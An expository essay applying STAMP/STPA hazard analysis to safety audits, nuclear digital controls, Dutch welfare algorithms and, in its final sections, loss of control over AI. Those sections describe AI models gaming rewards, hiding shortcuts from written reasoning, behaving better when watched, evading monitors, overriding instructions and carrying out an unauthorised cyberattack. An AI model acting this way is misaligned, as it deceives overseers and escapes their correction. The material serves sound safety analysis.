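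### Questions about a safety management system

An inspector can also check whether a company's managers can notice and correct such problems. The handbook sets out criteria for a safety management system, and Leveson's tutorial *Designing an Effective SMS* (2025) turns many of them into questions.

Leveson wants each level of management to have named safety duties, and someone to be responsible for checking that the management system itself works. She objects to making everyone responsible for safety, because then no one in particular is responsible. She also opposes leaving safety entirely to front-line staff, who know their own part of the work but may not see how it affects other parts.

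The company should assess every planned change, including temporary ones, before it takes effect, and use leading indicators to detect unplanned changes. If staff skip the assessments, managers should find out why, since the procedure may be too slow or difficult.

The company also needs an information system that records hazards, assumptions, audit results and investigations, and gives decision-makers the relevant parts. Leveson warns that too much raw data can be as dangerous as too little. She asks whether a company collects information mainly because the government requires it.

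To learn from incidents, the company should use investigators who do not report to the managers of the area where the incident happened. Someone must then check that staff have made the repairs and that the repairs work.

An inspector could turn three of these criteria into the following questions:

| Criterion | Audit question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned responsibilities | Who can stop work when a safety limit no longer holds, and when did they last do so? | The document granting that power, records of stoppages, and separate interviews with that person and the staff who would alert them |
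| Control of change | For each of the last ten changes to equipment, staffing or procedures, did someone assess the risk before it took effect? | Purchase orders, maintenance records and staff rotas, compared with the dates on the risk assessments |
| Learning from incidents | Did the repairs after the last serious incident work? | The investigators' recommendations, an inspection of each repair, and any later reports of the same problem |

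For the second question, the inspector should start with the purchase orders and rotas, because a change that nobody assessed will not appear in the assessment file. An inspector who only wrote down the manager's answers would encourage the paperwork culture that Leveson criticises.

Leveson describes the tutorial as what she has learned in 45 years of work on system safety. She supports the criteria with examples such as SUBSAFE, but does not compare the accident rates of companies that meet the criteria with those of companies that do not. Some of the criteria are also hard to audit. For instance, she wants leaders who are "passionate about safety", but a manager can easily sound passionate to pass an audit.

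### Digital controls in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators increasingly have to judge whether software is safe. Since identical copies of software can fail together, a plant may rely on a diverse backup, which works in a different way. A company applying for a licence might leave out this backup and argue that STPA has identified every significant hazard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would then have to decide how far to trust that analysis.

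The NRC sponsored a study by John Thomas, who helped develop STPA, to find out whether its staff could learn the method. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes 11 sessions attended by 59 NRC staff. The report's cover is dated September 2021, but the text mentions a standard published in February 2022. In the workshops, groups of two to eight people analysed two real nuclear systems without knowing what had gone wrong with them. The groups found important flaws that the original design teams had missed, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

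This is good evidence that NRC staff can learn the basics of STPA. It is weaker evidence that STPA works better than other methods, because no group tried another method for comparison and the systems already contained flaws that the older methods had missed, as in the fertiliser plant study. An expert was also available to answer questions about the process.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that NRC reviewers could use STPA to find unsafe interactions between software, equipment and people, and to work out more quickly what information is missing from an application. They also suggest that engineers could use the scenarios to design tests, and that the NRC could simplify its guidance on digital controls. The staff who took part agreed that STPA would complement the agency's existing reviews.

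Those staff also used a section of the report to describe what the NRC still lacked. They had no experience using STPA on the kind of application that worried them, in which the analysis largely replaces a diverse backup. The agency had no guidance for reviewing such an application and no criteria for judging whether the analysts were competent. It was unclear what further evidence a company should provide. The staff wanted to work on a real project with an expert before anyone wrote the guidance.

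In *Hazard Analysis*, Rebstock (2022), an engineer in the NRC's research office, disagrees about the order. He argues that the agency already knows enough to write review guidance, because reviewers can infer what a good analysis looks like from existing instructions for doing one. He has a point about urgency, since he expects companies to submit many more such analyses and STPA and related methods to become dominant for complex digital systems. But reviewers cannot learn from those instructions how much a weak team is likely to miss. The NRC could meet both concerns by drafting guidance now and revising it after a trial on a real project.

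Rebstock also acknowledges a serious limit. A reviewer can find errors in a hazard analysis but can't prove that nothing is missing. A second, independent analysis would give a rough estimate of how many scenarios were missed. Suppose the company's team finds 40 serious scenarios and the NRC's team finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The NRC's team has found 60 per cent of the company's scenarios. If it has found the same share of all scenarios, there are about 50 in total. Together the teams have found 46, which leaves about four. The true number is probably higher, because teams trained in the same method are likely to miss the same things. An applicant who relies on STPA in place of a diverse backup would need to explain what protects the plant from the scenarios both teams missed.

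None of these proposals was agency policy:

| Who | Position | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | STPA would complement the NRC's reviews and could simplify its guidance | Findings of a sponsored study |
| NRC staff who took part | The agency needs practical experience, review guidance and competence criteria first | Staff recommendations |
| Rebstock | The agency should write review guidance now | A research report that expressly does not change NRC guidance or positions |

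The NRC had already published some material on hazard analysis. A 2015 research letter covers how to review a hazard analysis, and a 2016 review standard for the NuScale reactor design has an appendix on the subject. Neither made STPA compulsory. In April 2022 the agency approved another research request, to evaluate whether STPA is adequate for finding common causes of failure in digital controls, but this did not mean it had accepted the method. The NRC would normally record acceptance in its regulatory guides or its Standard Review Plan, which sets out how staff review applications.

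### Training, upkeep and access

The Czech and American teams give very different estimates of how much training inspectors need. Lališ and colleagues expect a workshop of about three days to be enough for staff who work with STPA. Thomas and colleagues treat their sessions as only an introduction and refer to a full course of 80 hours, or two working weeks. The task may partly explain the difference, since a nuclear reviewer may have to judge an analysis on which a plant's licence depends. The NRC's main difficulty was finding times when staff could attend, and those who missed sessions became confused.

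The models also need regular updating, which Lališ and colleagues acknowledge is the main reason their procedure takes more time overall than ordinary oversight. If an authority oversaw 200 companies and spent two days a year updating each model, it would need about two full-time staff just for the updates. One general model for each type of company would take less work, but might not show how a particular airport divides its responsibilities. An inspector with an outdated model may keep checking a post that the company abolished last year.

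A regulator may also lack the legal power to obtain the feedback the model requires. An aviation authority can ask a company it certifies for internal documents, but may have no right to see the budget decisions of a foreign parent company. The Überlingen collision happened over Germany, in airspace that a Swiss centre controlled, and no single national authority oversaw both the centre's staffing and the airline's training. Even where the law requires reports, companies do not always make them. Leveson cites evidence that in some industries up to three-quarters of accidents may go unreported. If an airport's incident reports double, the airport may have become more dangerous, or its staff more willing to report.

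An inspector who cannot obtain the information can still record the gap as a finding. The authority can then seek an agreement with its foreign counterpart, ask lawmakers for the power to obtain it, or, if the law allows, make access a condition of the company's certificate.

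## Public-sector algorithms and who controls them

A regulator can demand documents from a company it certifies, but someone who applies for a welfare benefit usually cannot see the software that helps decide the case and may not know who could correct it. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an automated risk classification system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reports that many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars.

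*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) uses STPA to explain what went wrong inside the tax administration. Several divisions entered suspicions in one shared database under different standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had added or changed an entry. A "1x1" mark on a file meant only that someone should assess the case further, but debt collectors believed it meant proven fraud, which ruled out a personal payment plan.

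The administration also kept a watchlist of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, who stayed on it for 4.8 years on average. Its risk models flagged any signal about a listed person for a manual check, and until 2019 staff used data from the list to train and test those models. Suppose that 2 per cent of applications contain errors, whether or not the applicant is on the list. Officials check all 1,000 people on the list and find 20 errors, but check only 100 of 1,000 people who are not on it and find two. A model that treats unchecked people as error-free would rate listed people as ten times as risky.

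Enbergs and his co-authors took many of these facts from a report by the accountancy firm PwC. Their analysis shows that STAMP's concepts fit the scandal, but not that an STPA would have identified the risk beforehand.

### From car crashes to text-to-image models

Researchers had begun to move these ideas into AI a few years earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had framed accidents as machine learning problems, such as how a system can explore its surroundings without doing harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), first presented at a workshop in 2020, compared three of the earlier paper's five problems with real cases.

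In one case, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its driver was looking at a phone. Uber already had a safeguard, since its managers could review how drivers had behaved, but they "rarely did so". Raji and Dobbe write that federal investigators named the company's safety culture as the cause. Dobbe's 2022 account says, more accurately, that the investigators named the driver's role as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing one. On either account, a better algorithm for detecting pedestrians would have solved only part of the problem.

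The workshop paper presents this view without citing Leveson. Dobbe, who trained in control engineering and works at Delft University of Technology, made the connection in 2022 by applying seven lessons from her book to AI. One of his examples is crime-prediction software. Engineers can adjust it to meet a statistical test of fairness, but police may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and those arrests become the next model's training data. He also extends Leveson's participatory audit to the people the software affects.

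Two studies then examined whether AI developers could use STPA. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained STPA in about five minutes, using a new surgical technique as the example, and discussed it with them for another ten. Participants liked its structure, especially that it starts from what people stand to lose. But they doubted that it would work for a model with no fixed use, and one product manager called such methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Because the interviews recorded only first impressions, they can indicate whether developers would welcome STPA but not how well it works.

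The second study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis to text-to-image software. The researchers drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such software. They analysed how a company prepares the training data and builds the product, and how a filmmaker might use it. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

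STPA identified 47 unsafe control actions, and the older method identified 47 failure modes. Both showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words used by particular social groups. STPA also identified problems between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late. The researchers compared their findings with published concerns about such software, but nobody has checked the lists against failures that occurred later.

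Later work has mostly adapted the method or argued for it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) turned STPA into a guideline for AI, applied its concepts in three case studies and tried the guideline out on graduate students. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* found five types of hazard in a fraud detection model formerly used by a major Dutch city, and considered which of these hazards could have been reduced by better explanations of the model's decisions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applied the same argument to the International AI Safety Report, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) drew lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl.

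Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, interviewed 12 Dutch professionals who design, manage or supervise public algorithms. The interviewees did not mention explicit safety constraints, control structures or drift towards higher risk. Delfos and colleagues conclude that these subjects deserve more attention. But they start from the hypothesis that systems theory suits machine learning best, so the omissions could also mean that practitioners manage without it.

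Dobbe co-authored much of the public-sector work, including the main study below, so the approach has had few independent tests in this field.

### Mapping a welfare algorithm

Many governments now publish algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms they use. The Dutch national register's stated goals include making government easier to control. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a register can do this by studying a pseudonymous Dutch city. The city's register listed 18 algorithms in use and two retired ones.

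They chose Avola, which helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The contractor Bizzomate built it to apply the written law as a set of rules, which legal experts check. Unlike the tax administration's risk models, Avola does not learn from data. According to the register, Avola is advisory and a caseworker makes every final decision.

Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, three of them in algorithm governance and one as Avola's product owner, who commissions its development and maintenance. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two for civil society organisations concerned with digital rights and open government. No caseworkers, benefit claimants or developers took part. The researchers left out developers because the study focused more on the register than on Avola. They also argue that ombudsmen and campaigners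 already act for the people affected and have the expertise to pursue a case.

The researchers first interviewed the city's staff, read internal documents and drew a preliminary map. Six of the eight participants then attended one of two three-hour workshops, one for city staff and one for outsiders. After a short introduction to STPA, each person worked alone for 40 minutes with a large printed copy of the map and 11 questions, such as what was missing from it and where they would place themselves on it. They spent another 40 minutes comparing notes and adding to their maps. The researchers merged the six maps into one and did the rest of the STPA themselves.

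Each group saw different gaps. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve algorithms, whom the register had left out. The campaigners added ways to complain outside the city government, such as the data protection authority and the courts. They asked who had carried out the risk assessments, when, and for which version of Avola. They also asked what Avola's incident reports contained, what anyone did about them, and who held Bizzomate to account.

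The ombudsman's staff contributed the least. One said their work concerned "the human interest" and that mapping systems was a completely different way of thinking. The other pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

The researchers' access to internal documents was important because a feedback link missing from the register may still exist in the city. In this case, the feedback was missing from both. The register gives only a "yes" on whether the city had assessed Avola's effect on fundamental rights. The assessment itself contained no evidence of rights violations, but it also had no error figures. Whoever completed it was asked how the city measured errors and answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. According to a quotation in the researchers' interview questions, the assessment also described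 instruments for monitoring, steering and accountability as "missing or still under development".

According to de Troya and colleagues, the register raised more questions than it answered, and the participants' contributions revealed hazards that it did not show. They recommend involving expert outsiders in the design of registers, and consider mapping useful in itself because it lets people question one another. The study supports the conclusion about the register well, but it is weaker evidence for the value of participation, because the most serious finding, the lack of error figures, came from a document that an analyst could have read without a workshop. A fairer test would give a second team the same documents but no participants, and compare the hazards each team found.

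### One wrong refusal

De Troya and colleagues describe four hypothetical loss scenarios that together trace a single mistake up through the levels of city government. They report no actual wrongful refusal.

Suppose a woman is eligible for benefits, but a government database holds out-of-date information about her. Avola applies the correct rule to that information and recommends refusal. The caseworker can overrule the recommendation, but a campaigner suspected that caseworkers short of time would avoid doing so because they might have to justify it to quality assurance staff.

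The woman's complaint goes to her caseworker, who may correct the mistake, but nothing in the assessment shows that anyone looks for patterns across complaints. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Avola handles 5,000 applications a year and one faulty data feed causes ten wrong refusals. If two of the ten applicants complain, different caseworkers will probably handle their complaints. Each error then looks like an isolated mistake, and nobody asks Bizzomate for a change.

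This table sets out who could act on such an error and what they would know about it:

| Who | What they can do | What they learn about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Reject Avola's advice in one case | Complaints about that case |
| Product owner | Commission changes | No error rate, because the city does not track one |
| Bizzomate | Change the software | Incident reports, whose contents the register does not explain |
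| Aldermen, the politicians in charge | Approve or reject Avola before the city uses it | The results of risk assessments |
| Municipal ombudsman | Investigate, with the city obliged to cooperate | Complaints that residents bring, and documents that mention "legal tests" without describing them |
| Civil court | Rule on a claim against the city or Bizzomate | Whatever evidence the parties can obtain |

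The caseworker hears about the error first but cannot change Avola. The aldermen could have blocked its use, but the assessment they receive contains no error figures. The study does not identify who could switch Avola off once it is running. The city has retired two algorithms, so someone must have the power to switch them off, and an auditor should ask early on who that is.

Residents can contest a decision more easily than the software behind it. They can complain, go to the ombudsman or sue, and according to the assessment they can request records that include Avola's advice. But to show that Avola itself is at fault, they would need to know how often it is wrong. The city has not measured this, so a freedom of information request would not reveal it, and the campaigners thought such requests were too difficult for most residents.

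The city could close much of this gap cheaply. Whenever someone complains or a caseworker overrules a recommendation, staff could record the rule and data source behind it. The product owner could review the totals each month and report them to the aldermen. In the invented example, two complaints about the same data feed would then appear side by side.

### Disagreement about what counts as a loss

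Everyone at Moerdijk wanted to prevent an explosion, including the company, which stood to lose its reactor. A welfare office has less reason to notice a wrongful refusal, because the refusal saves it money unless the applicant appeals. Applicants may be too poor, ill or worried about future payments to appeal. A low number of complaints, like a low number of incident reports at airports, does not prove that the system works well.

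People may also disagree about which outcome is worse. Imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 are eligible. Under strict checks, the office refuses 40 eligible people and pays 10 ineligible ones. Under lenient checks, it refuses 10 eligible people and pays 40 ineligible ones. Each policy produces 50 mistakes, so both are 95 per cent accurate. A finance director might call the strict policy safer, while a claimant who could lose their home would choose the lenient one.

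STPA requires analysts to write down the losses but provides no way to settle disagreements about which losses to include. The published analysis of Avola lists three losses, which are denial of benefits, declining system performance, and being unable to contest a decision. It does not list payments to ineligible people, although taxpayers could reasonably want to prevent those too. The workshop participants concentrated on the map, and the researchers wrote the analysis later, so the workshops did not test whether the different groups would have agreed on the losses. An auditor should ask each group for its own list before drawing anything, and report any conflicts so that elected politicians can decide them.

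Sometimes people object to a system's purpose. If the law is harsh, Avola can apply it perfectly and still ruin someone. Rismani and colleagues similarly argued in 2022 that STPA might make software that classifies people by gender marginally safer, but could not address concerns about whether to automate the classification at all. Dobbe is more hopeful, and suggests that spelling out safety constraints can help people see when they should not use AI. That can work when no design meets the constraint, but someone must first agree to the constraint.

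Analysts' choice of what to leave out of a model matters as much as their choice of what to call a loss. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) calls such omissions "fundamentally political choices". For example, a caseworker's time pressure appears nowhere in Avola's rules or the city's register, but it may determine whether human review catches anything.

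### Is there a hierarchy to draw?

In Leveson's diagrams, control runs down from the legislature to the machine. This describes part of the city well, because the aldermen can reject an algorithm and the product owner manages the contractor's work.

Other relationships fit less easily. The ombudsman mainly investigates and mediates. Campaigners have no formal power over the city and rely on research, publicity and persuasion, and a court acts only if someone sues. City staff placed the Ministry of the Interior above the City Council, the House of Representatives above the ministry, and the Senate at the top. But although the Senate can reject a bill that the House has passed, it cannot give the House orders, and neither chamber normally tells a council how to run its software. Residents are subject to Avola's advice but also elect the council.

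*Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) rejects the idea of a controller at the top: "No central controller enforces constraints in a sociotechnical system." It proposes that engineers describe the commitments independent parties make to one another. For example, the city might owe an applicant a reasoned decision, and Bizzomate might owe the city a correction. Some of the practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed also feared that drawing every relationship as a control loop would misrepresent how people deal with each other.

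Those who use STAMP reply that it can show conflicts over control even when no single controller sits at the top. Dobbe counts laws, organisational rules and culture as forms of control, so a controller need not be a boss. The model also allows several controllers to act on the same process, and the Avola map includes horizontal lines for exchanges of information. The best evidence for this reply is the childcare scandal, where looking for shared control revealed that several divisions were changing the same database under different standards.

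De Troya and colleagues concede part of the objection, acknowledging that their methods impose a particular understanding on the world. Dobbe also concedes that system safety methods will always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", but he thinks this is acceptable if analysts acknowledge it openly and give vulnerable people a say in the design.

However, if a court order, a newspaper campaign and a workplace habit can all be control actions, readers can't tell from an arrow whether anyone has to obey. The broad definition also leads the Avola analysis to list "Citizen unable to contest Avola" as an unsafe control action. In the STPA handbook, such an action belongs to a controller, and the citizen here controls nothing. A more accurate entry would be that the city does not give the citizen the reasons and records needed for a complaint, which also makes clear that the city must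 fix the problem.

The hierarchy is therefore useful where one body can give another orders, but it can also suggest authority that does not exist. An auditor can test each downward arrow by asking what the upper body may legally require and what happens if the lower one refuses. If nothing happens, the arrow should carry a label such as "can publish criticism" or "can sue". A list of commitments can cover relationships between equals, such as two agencies' promise to correct shared data. The list would show which agency had broken its promise, but the auditor would still need to find out whether anyone could enforce it.

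## Hazard analysis of losing control over AI

A city can retire a welfare algorithm that works badly if someone there has the power to do so. Many AI researchers fear that people will build systems that nobody can correct or stop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes this loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Some researchers picture a powerful system escaping from a developer's laboratory. Others expect people to depend on AI more and more until they no longer meaningfully oversee it.

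STAMP seems to suit both fears because it treats every accident as a case of inadequate control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it to list ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two other methods to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. Sean Fillingham worked on both papers, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

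### Controller and controlled process

An AI system can be the controller in a control loop or part of the process being controlled. As the controller, it decides how to act on something else, as the computer did at the English chemical reactor, although an AI's rules come largely from training. The analyst then asks whether the AI's process model is accurate. When the AI is part of the controlled process, people watch it, correct it and switch it off, so the analyst asks whether the people in charge understand it and can still stop it.

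In Carlucci and colleagues' diagram, the coding agent is controlled by people and also controls the company's code. Safety staff can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. A software engineer gives it instructions, changes its permissions and can also stop it. The agent controls the code by writing changes and running commands. Harm can therefore start with the engineer's mistaken assumptions about the agent or the agent's own mistakes about the code.

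Barrett and colleagues examine only the second place in detail, with human controllers overseeing a system that contains an AI. They argue that STPA is a reasonable tool because it already handles systems that include people, who can also be hard to read and may deceive. They point out that a chief executive controls an organisation of thousands that is collectively far more capable than any one person. The comparison shows that a controller need not be cleverer than what it controls. But employees also help an executive by reporting one another, as the laboratory worker did at the Tacoma foundry, and nobody knows whether AI systems would do the same. Barrett and colleagues accept that the speed of AI, the pressure of its training and the scale of its possible deception may make it fundamentally different from people.

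### Causes in each part of the loop

Their main product is a table of possible causes, which they sort by the part of the loop where the trouble starts. This is a condensed version:

| Part of the loop | How people could lose control |
|---|---|
| The controllers' rules | Safety constraints are missing, vague or out of date. Staff relax them after a quiet period, react too slowly, or will not stop a system on which the organisation depends. |
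| The controllers' process model | Staff are wrong about the AI's goals, overestimate or underestimate its abilities, or do not notice that conditions have changed since the tests. |
| The controlled process | The AI pursues goals that nobody intended, ranks its goals in the wrong order, or disregards an instruction because following it would be unsafe. |
| Commands and feedback | Updates take effect late, or reports are missing, wrong or misleading. |

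Much of the table would also apply to ordinary software. The managers at Bhopal also relaxed their safeguards while nothing went wrong, and a company may hesitate to switch off its accounting system for the same reasons it would hesitate to switch off an AI. An organisation can work on these causes now, without settling how dangerous future AI will be.

An AI that disregards an unsafe instruction may prevent an accident, but people have still lost control because they cannot tell in advance whether its next refusal will be wise. If they force the instruction through, they may cause the harm that the refusal prevented.

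Barrett and colleagues classify a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, partly under the controllers' process model. This is sensible for operators, who usually cannot retrain a system but can stop assuming that it has the goals they wanted and restrict what it may do.

The table is a set of prompts for the analyst. Each row gives the hazard only as an unmet safety constraint "X", which the analyst has to specify for a particular system. Barrett and colleagues compare the rows to guide words, the kind of prompt a HAZOP team uses. A list of prompts helps people remember known causes but helps less with causes its writers did not think of.

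### An intelligence agency's chat monitor

To try out the table, Barrett and colleagues imagine an intelligence agency with legal access to terrorism suspects' group chats. An AI agent reads the chats and flags any in which suspects seem to be planning a bombing, and intelligence officers act on the flags. Other staff oversee the agent by checking samples of flagged and unflagged chats and comparing the flags with what the agency learns from other sources. They can update the agent, change the terms it looks for, or take it out of service.

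The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is an unidentified bomb threat. The overseers might leave a poorly performing agent in service or withdraw it too late. They might also make an unnecessary update that causes new errors, or return the agent to service because they wrongly believe it is safe.

Losses can arise at different points in the control loop. An overseer may miscalculate the error rate from the samples, or suspects may adopt a new code while the overseers still rely on old test results. An update may take so long to approve that threats go undetected in the meantime. An agent trained to value privacy may decline to flag a chat if doing so would identify somebody. The agent may also behave better on chats it expects people to check, so the samples look better than the rest of its work.

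Even if the agent behaved the same way throughout, the samples would be weak feedback. Suppose ten of 100,000 unflagged chats contain a real threat, and the overseers check 1,000 at random. They would miss all ten about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰). Information from other sources deserves more weight because it does not pass through the agent. If an agency learned of a plot from an informant and then found the suspects' chats unflagged, it would have firm evidence of a fault.

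The example lists only one loss. It accounts for innocent people whom the agent wrongly flags mainly through a false alarm rate that the overseers must keep within limits. Those people would probably list wrongful suspicion as a separate loss.

Barrett and colleagues found their framework "straightforward to apply" to this case, but this is only mildly encouraging because they wrote both the framework and the case.

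They also leave a lot out:

- several AI agents that interact
- systems that improve themselves or alter their own training
- AI as the controller, or people and AI sharing that role
- systems with no single controller
- people who deliberately undermine control
- managers and regulators above the human controllers, except where they set safety constraints
- every stage of an AI's life except its operation

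Some of these are already ordinary. Carlucci and colleagues describe one AI company where parallel agents share code and findings by design. Leaving out managers and regulators also removes the part of STAMP that explained the most about the Moerdijk accident.

### When safeguards fall behind the model

The second paper restores some of those upper levels by modelling a generic AI company, which Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from developers' safety documents, legislation and research. They assume that the company monitors its agents, restricts their permissions, investigates incidents and has people review code. They define control as lost when people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. The definition includes timing because a company could keep all of these powers but use them too late.

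One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual abilities or autonomy. Put together, their findings allow an analyst to trace it through the organisation:

1. The constraint is that safeguards must match or exceed the model's abilities at all times. If they fall behind, the company must notice, and then either strengthen them or confine the model to work that they can cover.
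2. The decision comes when a more capable model is ready and staff want to use it internally before testing is complete. Somebody must decide whether to allow this, and with what restrictions.
3. The unsafe control action is that safety staff stop the agent too late, after it has already produced something harmful.
4. In one scenario, staff see the danger but the approval procedure takes too long. In another, the warning waits in a queue.
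5. The feedback needed includes test results for the new model, a check that monitors tuned to the old model still work on the new one, the time from each alert to an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the permission rules.

An example with invented times shows how the fourth step could happen. An agent works for eight hours and makes a harmful change after the first hour. If people review the session half an hour after it ends, the review is prompt, but they see the change seven and a half hours after it was made. Carlucci and colleagues propose slowing the agent down or holding back its output until oversight catches up.

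The constraint needs tightening, as Leveson's did at the English reactor. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do, since tests can reveal some of its abilities but can hardly rule out others. An auditor could more easily check compliance with a rule that staff must test the monitors on a new model before it receives the old model's permissions.

The second step depends on who has authority. Carlucci and colleagues report that the public documents name an official who can approve temporary use before a full audit, but nobody who can cut deployment back. Their own list of control actions also has that official deciding to "authorise or restrict" deployment, which weakens the contrast. A narrower but still important gap remains, since the documents describe pausing a model already in use, or falling back to a weaker one, without naming who decides or what information would prompt the decision.

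### Three methods on one coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues judged that HAZOP, fault trees and similar methods depend too much on failed components or on a well-defined design. They also rejected calculating a probability, because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened and researchers have no agreed way to divide one into steps. Instead, they ran STPA alongside Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). They used STECA to look for gaps in the written plan for a system, and FRAM to examine how normal variations in people's work can combine to cause harm.

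| Method | What it asks | An example of what it found | Main limit here |
|---|---|---|---|
| STECA | Does the plan say who does what, and with what feedback? | No named owner for the rules on what the agent may access | The owner may exist inside the company |
| STPA | Which control actions could be unsafe, and why? | Safety staff stop the agent too late | A simplified diagram and no operating data |
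| FRAM | Could safeguards weaken while everybody works normally? | Staff gradually relax several safeguards at once | It needs observation of real work, and assumes that nobody is working against the safeguards |

FRAM's result is the most useful addition to the trace above. The same policies affect the engineer's work, the agent's permissions, the code review and the monitoring, so pressure for speed can weaken all of them at once. If three independent safeguards each miss one problem in ten, one problem in a thousand gets past all three. If the same pressure raises each miss rate to three in ten, no single safeguard has changed dramatically, but 27 problems in a thousand get past all three.

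Using FRAM also drew attention to reviewers who read the agent's explanation of its code before the code itself. They may then check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. A company could have some reviewers read the code first.

The methods overlap more than the table suggests. Carlucci and colleagues' STPA scenarios include people who grow used to warning signs, which is a form of drift, and Leveson's theory included drift from the start. One team ran all three methods in parallel on the same public sources, with no flaw hidden for the team to find, so the comparison did not test which method works best. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

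The STPA scenarios also call for some care. A language model helped to generate about 250, and another instance of it grouped them into 35 general types. The researchers say they independently verified the scenarios, but warn that the model's help may have skewed which possibilities they considered. Using a language model to help list the dangers of language models also comes close to another of their eight hazards, that an AI system influences the criteria people use to evaluate it. To check for such skew, people could write their own scenarios for a few control actions before seeing the model's, then compare the two lists.

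### A penalty that damaged the feedback

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes these records as a boon for safety researchers, but warns that they don't always reflect what the model is thinking. In STAMP's terms, the written reasoning is feedback, and people can damage it without meaning to.

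*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without properly doing the task, accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, measured by how often related words appeared. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, and signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

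Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with that last figure. It would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. Staff would have seen a modest improvement if they counted only the shortcuts it mentioned, and a large one if they counted the words, even though the total number of shortcuts had grown by about a quarter.

The stuck pressure gauge in the first section gave a wrong reading because it had broken. Here the controllers' own action distorted the reading, as safety rewards did in California's construction industry. Training that penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts can make it mention them less without making it take fewer, so this distortion can occur even if the model isn't plotting.

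The run was small and was not part of training any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them to stop. The comparison does not establish that the penalty also caused the rise in shortcuts. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

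STPA can express that policy as a constraint and show who has to enforce it. The controller is the team that trains the model, and the control action is the penalty, which becomes unsafe when it acts on reasoning that other staff use for oversight. Since this penalty reached the reasoning by accident, a written policy would not be enough. Somebody would also have to check what each penalty acts on before a run starts, and compare the model's reasoning with its solutions afterwards.

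### A process that may model its controller

Google's example required only a system that learns, but the main objection to using STAMP for advanced AI concerns systems that might also anticipate what their overseers will do. Classical control engineering assumes that the process being controlled has no model of its controller. Gas in a pressure vessel does not behave differently because somebody is reading the gauge, but an AI system might. Schoen, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

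STAMP can at least represent a controlled process that has a model of its controller, because it covers people as well as equipment. Staff who tidy up before an audit have a model of the auditor, as did the foundry director who falsified steel tests for the Navy. Barrett and colleagues' table includes an AI with a model of its human controller. STPA also works from the worst case, so an analyst can examine what would happen if a report were misleading without first estimating how likely deception is.

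*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains why adding a monitor may not be enough to keep control of an AI. Suppose that an AI in training gains ten extra points by breaking a safety rule but loses 50 if the monitor notices. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, the average penalty is five points, so training favours breaking the rule. If it catches three in ten, the average penalty is 15 points, so training favours obedience. Baum worries that further training may also make the AI better at escaping notice, which would lower the average penalty again and make the system less safe.

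Baum offers this as an explanation of the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. The argument analyses incentives and does not report an experiment, so it shows how training could go wrong but not how often it does. It is still a reason to doubt any safety constraint that relies on one monitor, particularly if developers also use that monitor's verdicts in training.

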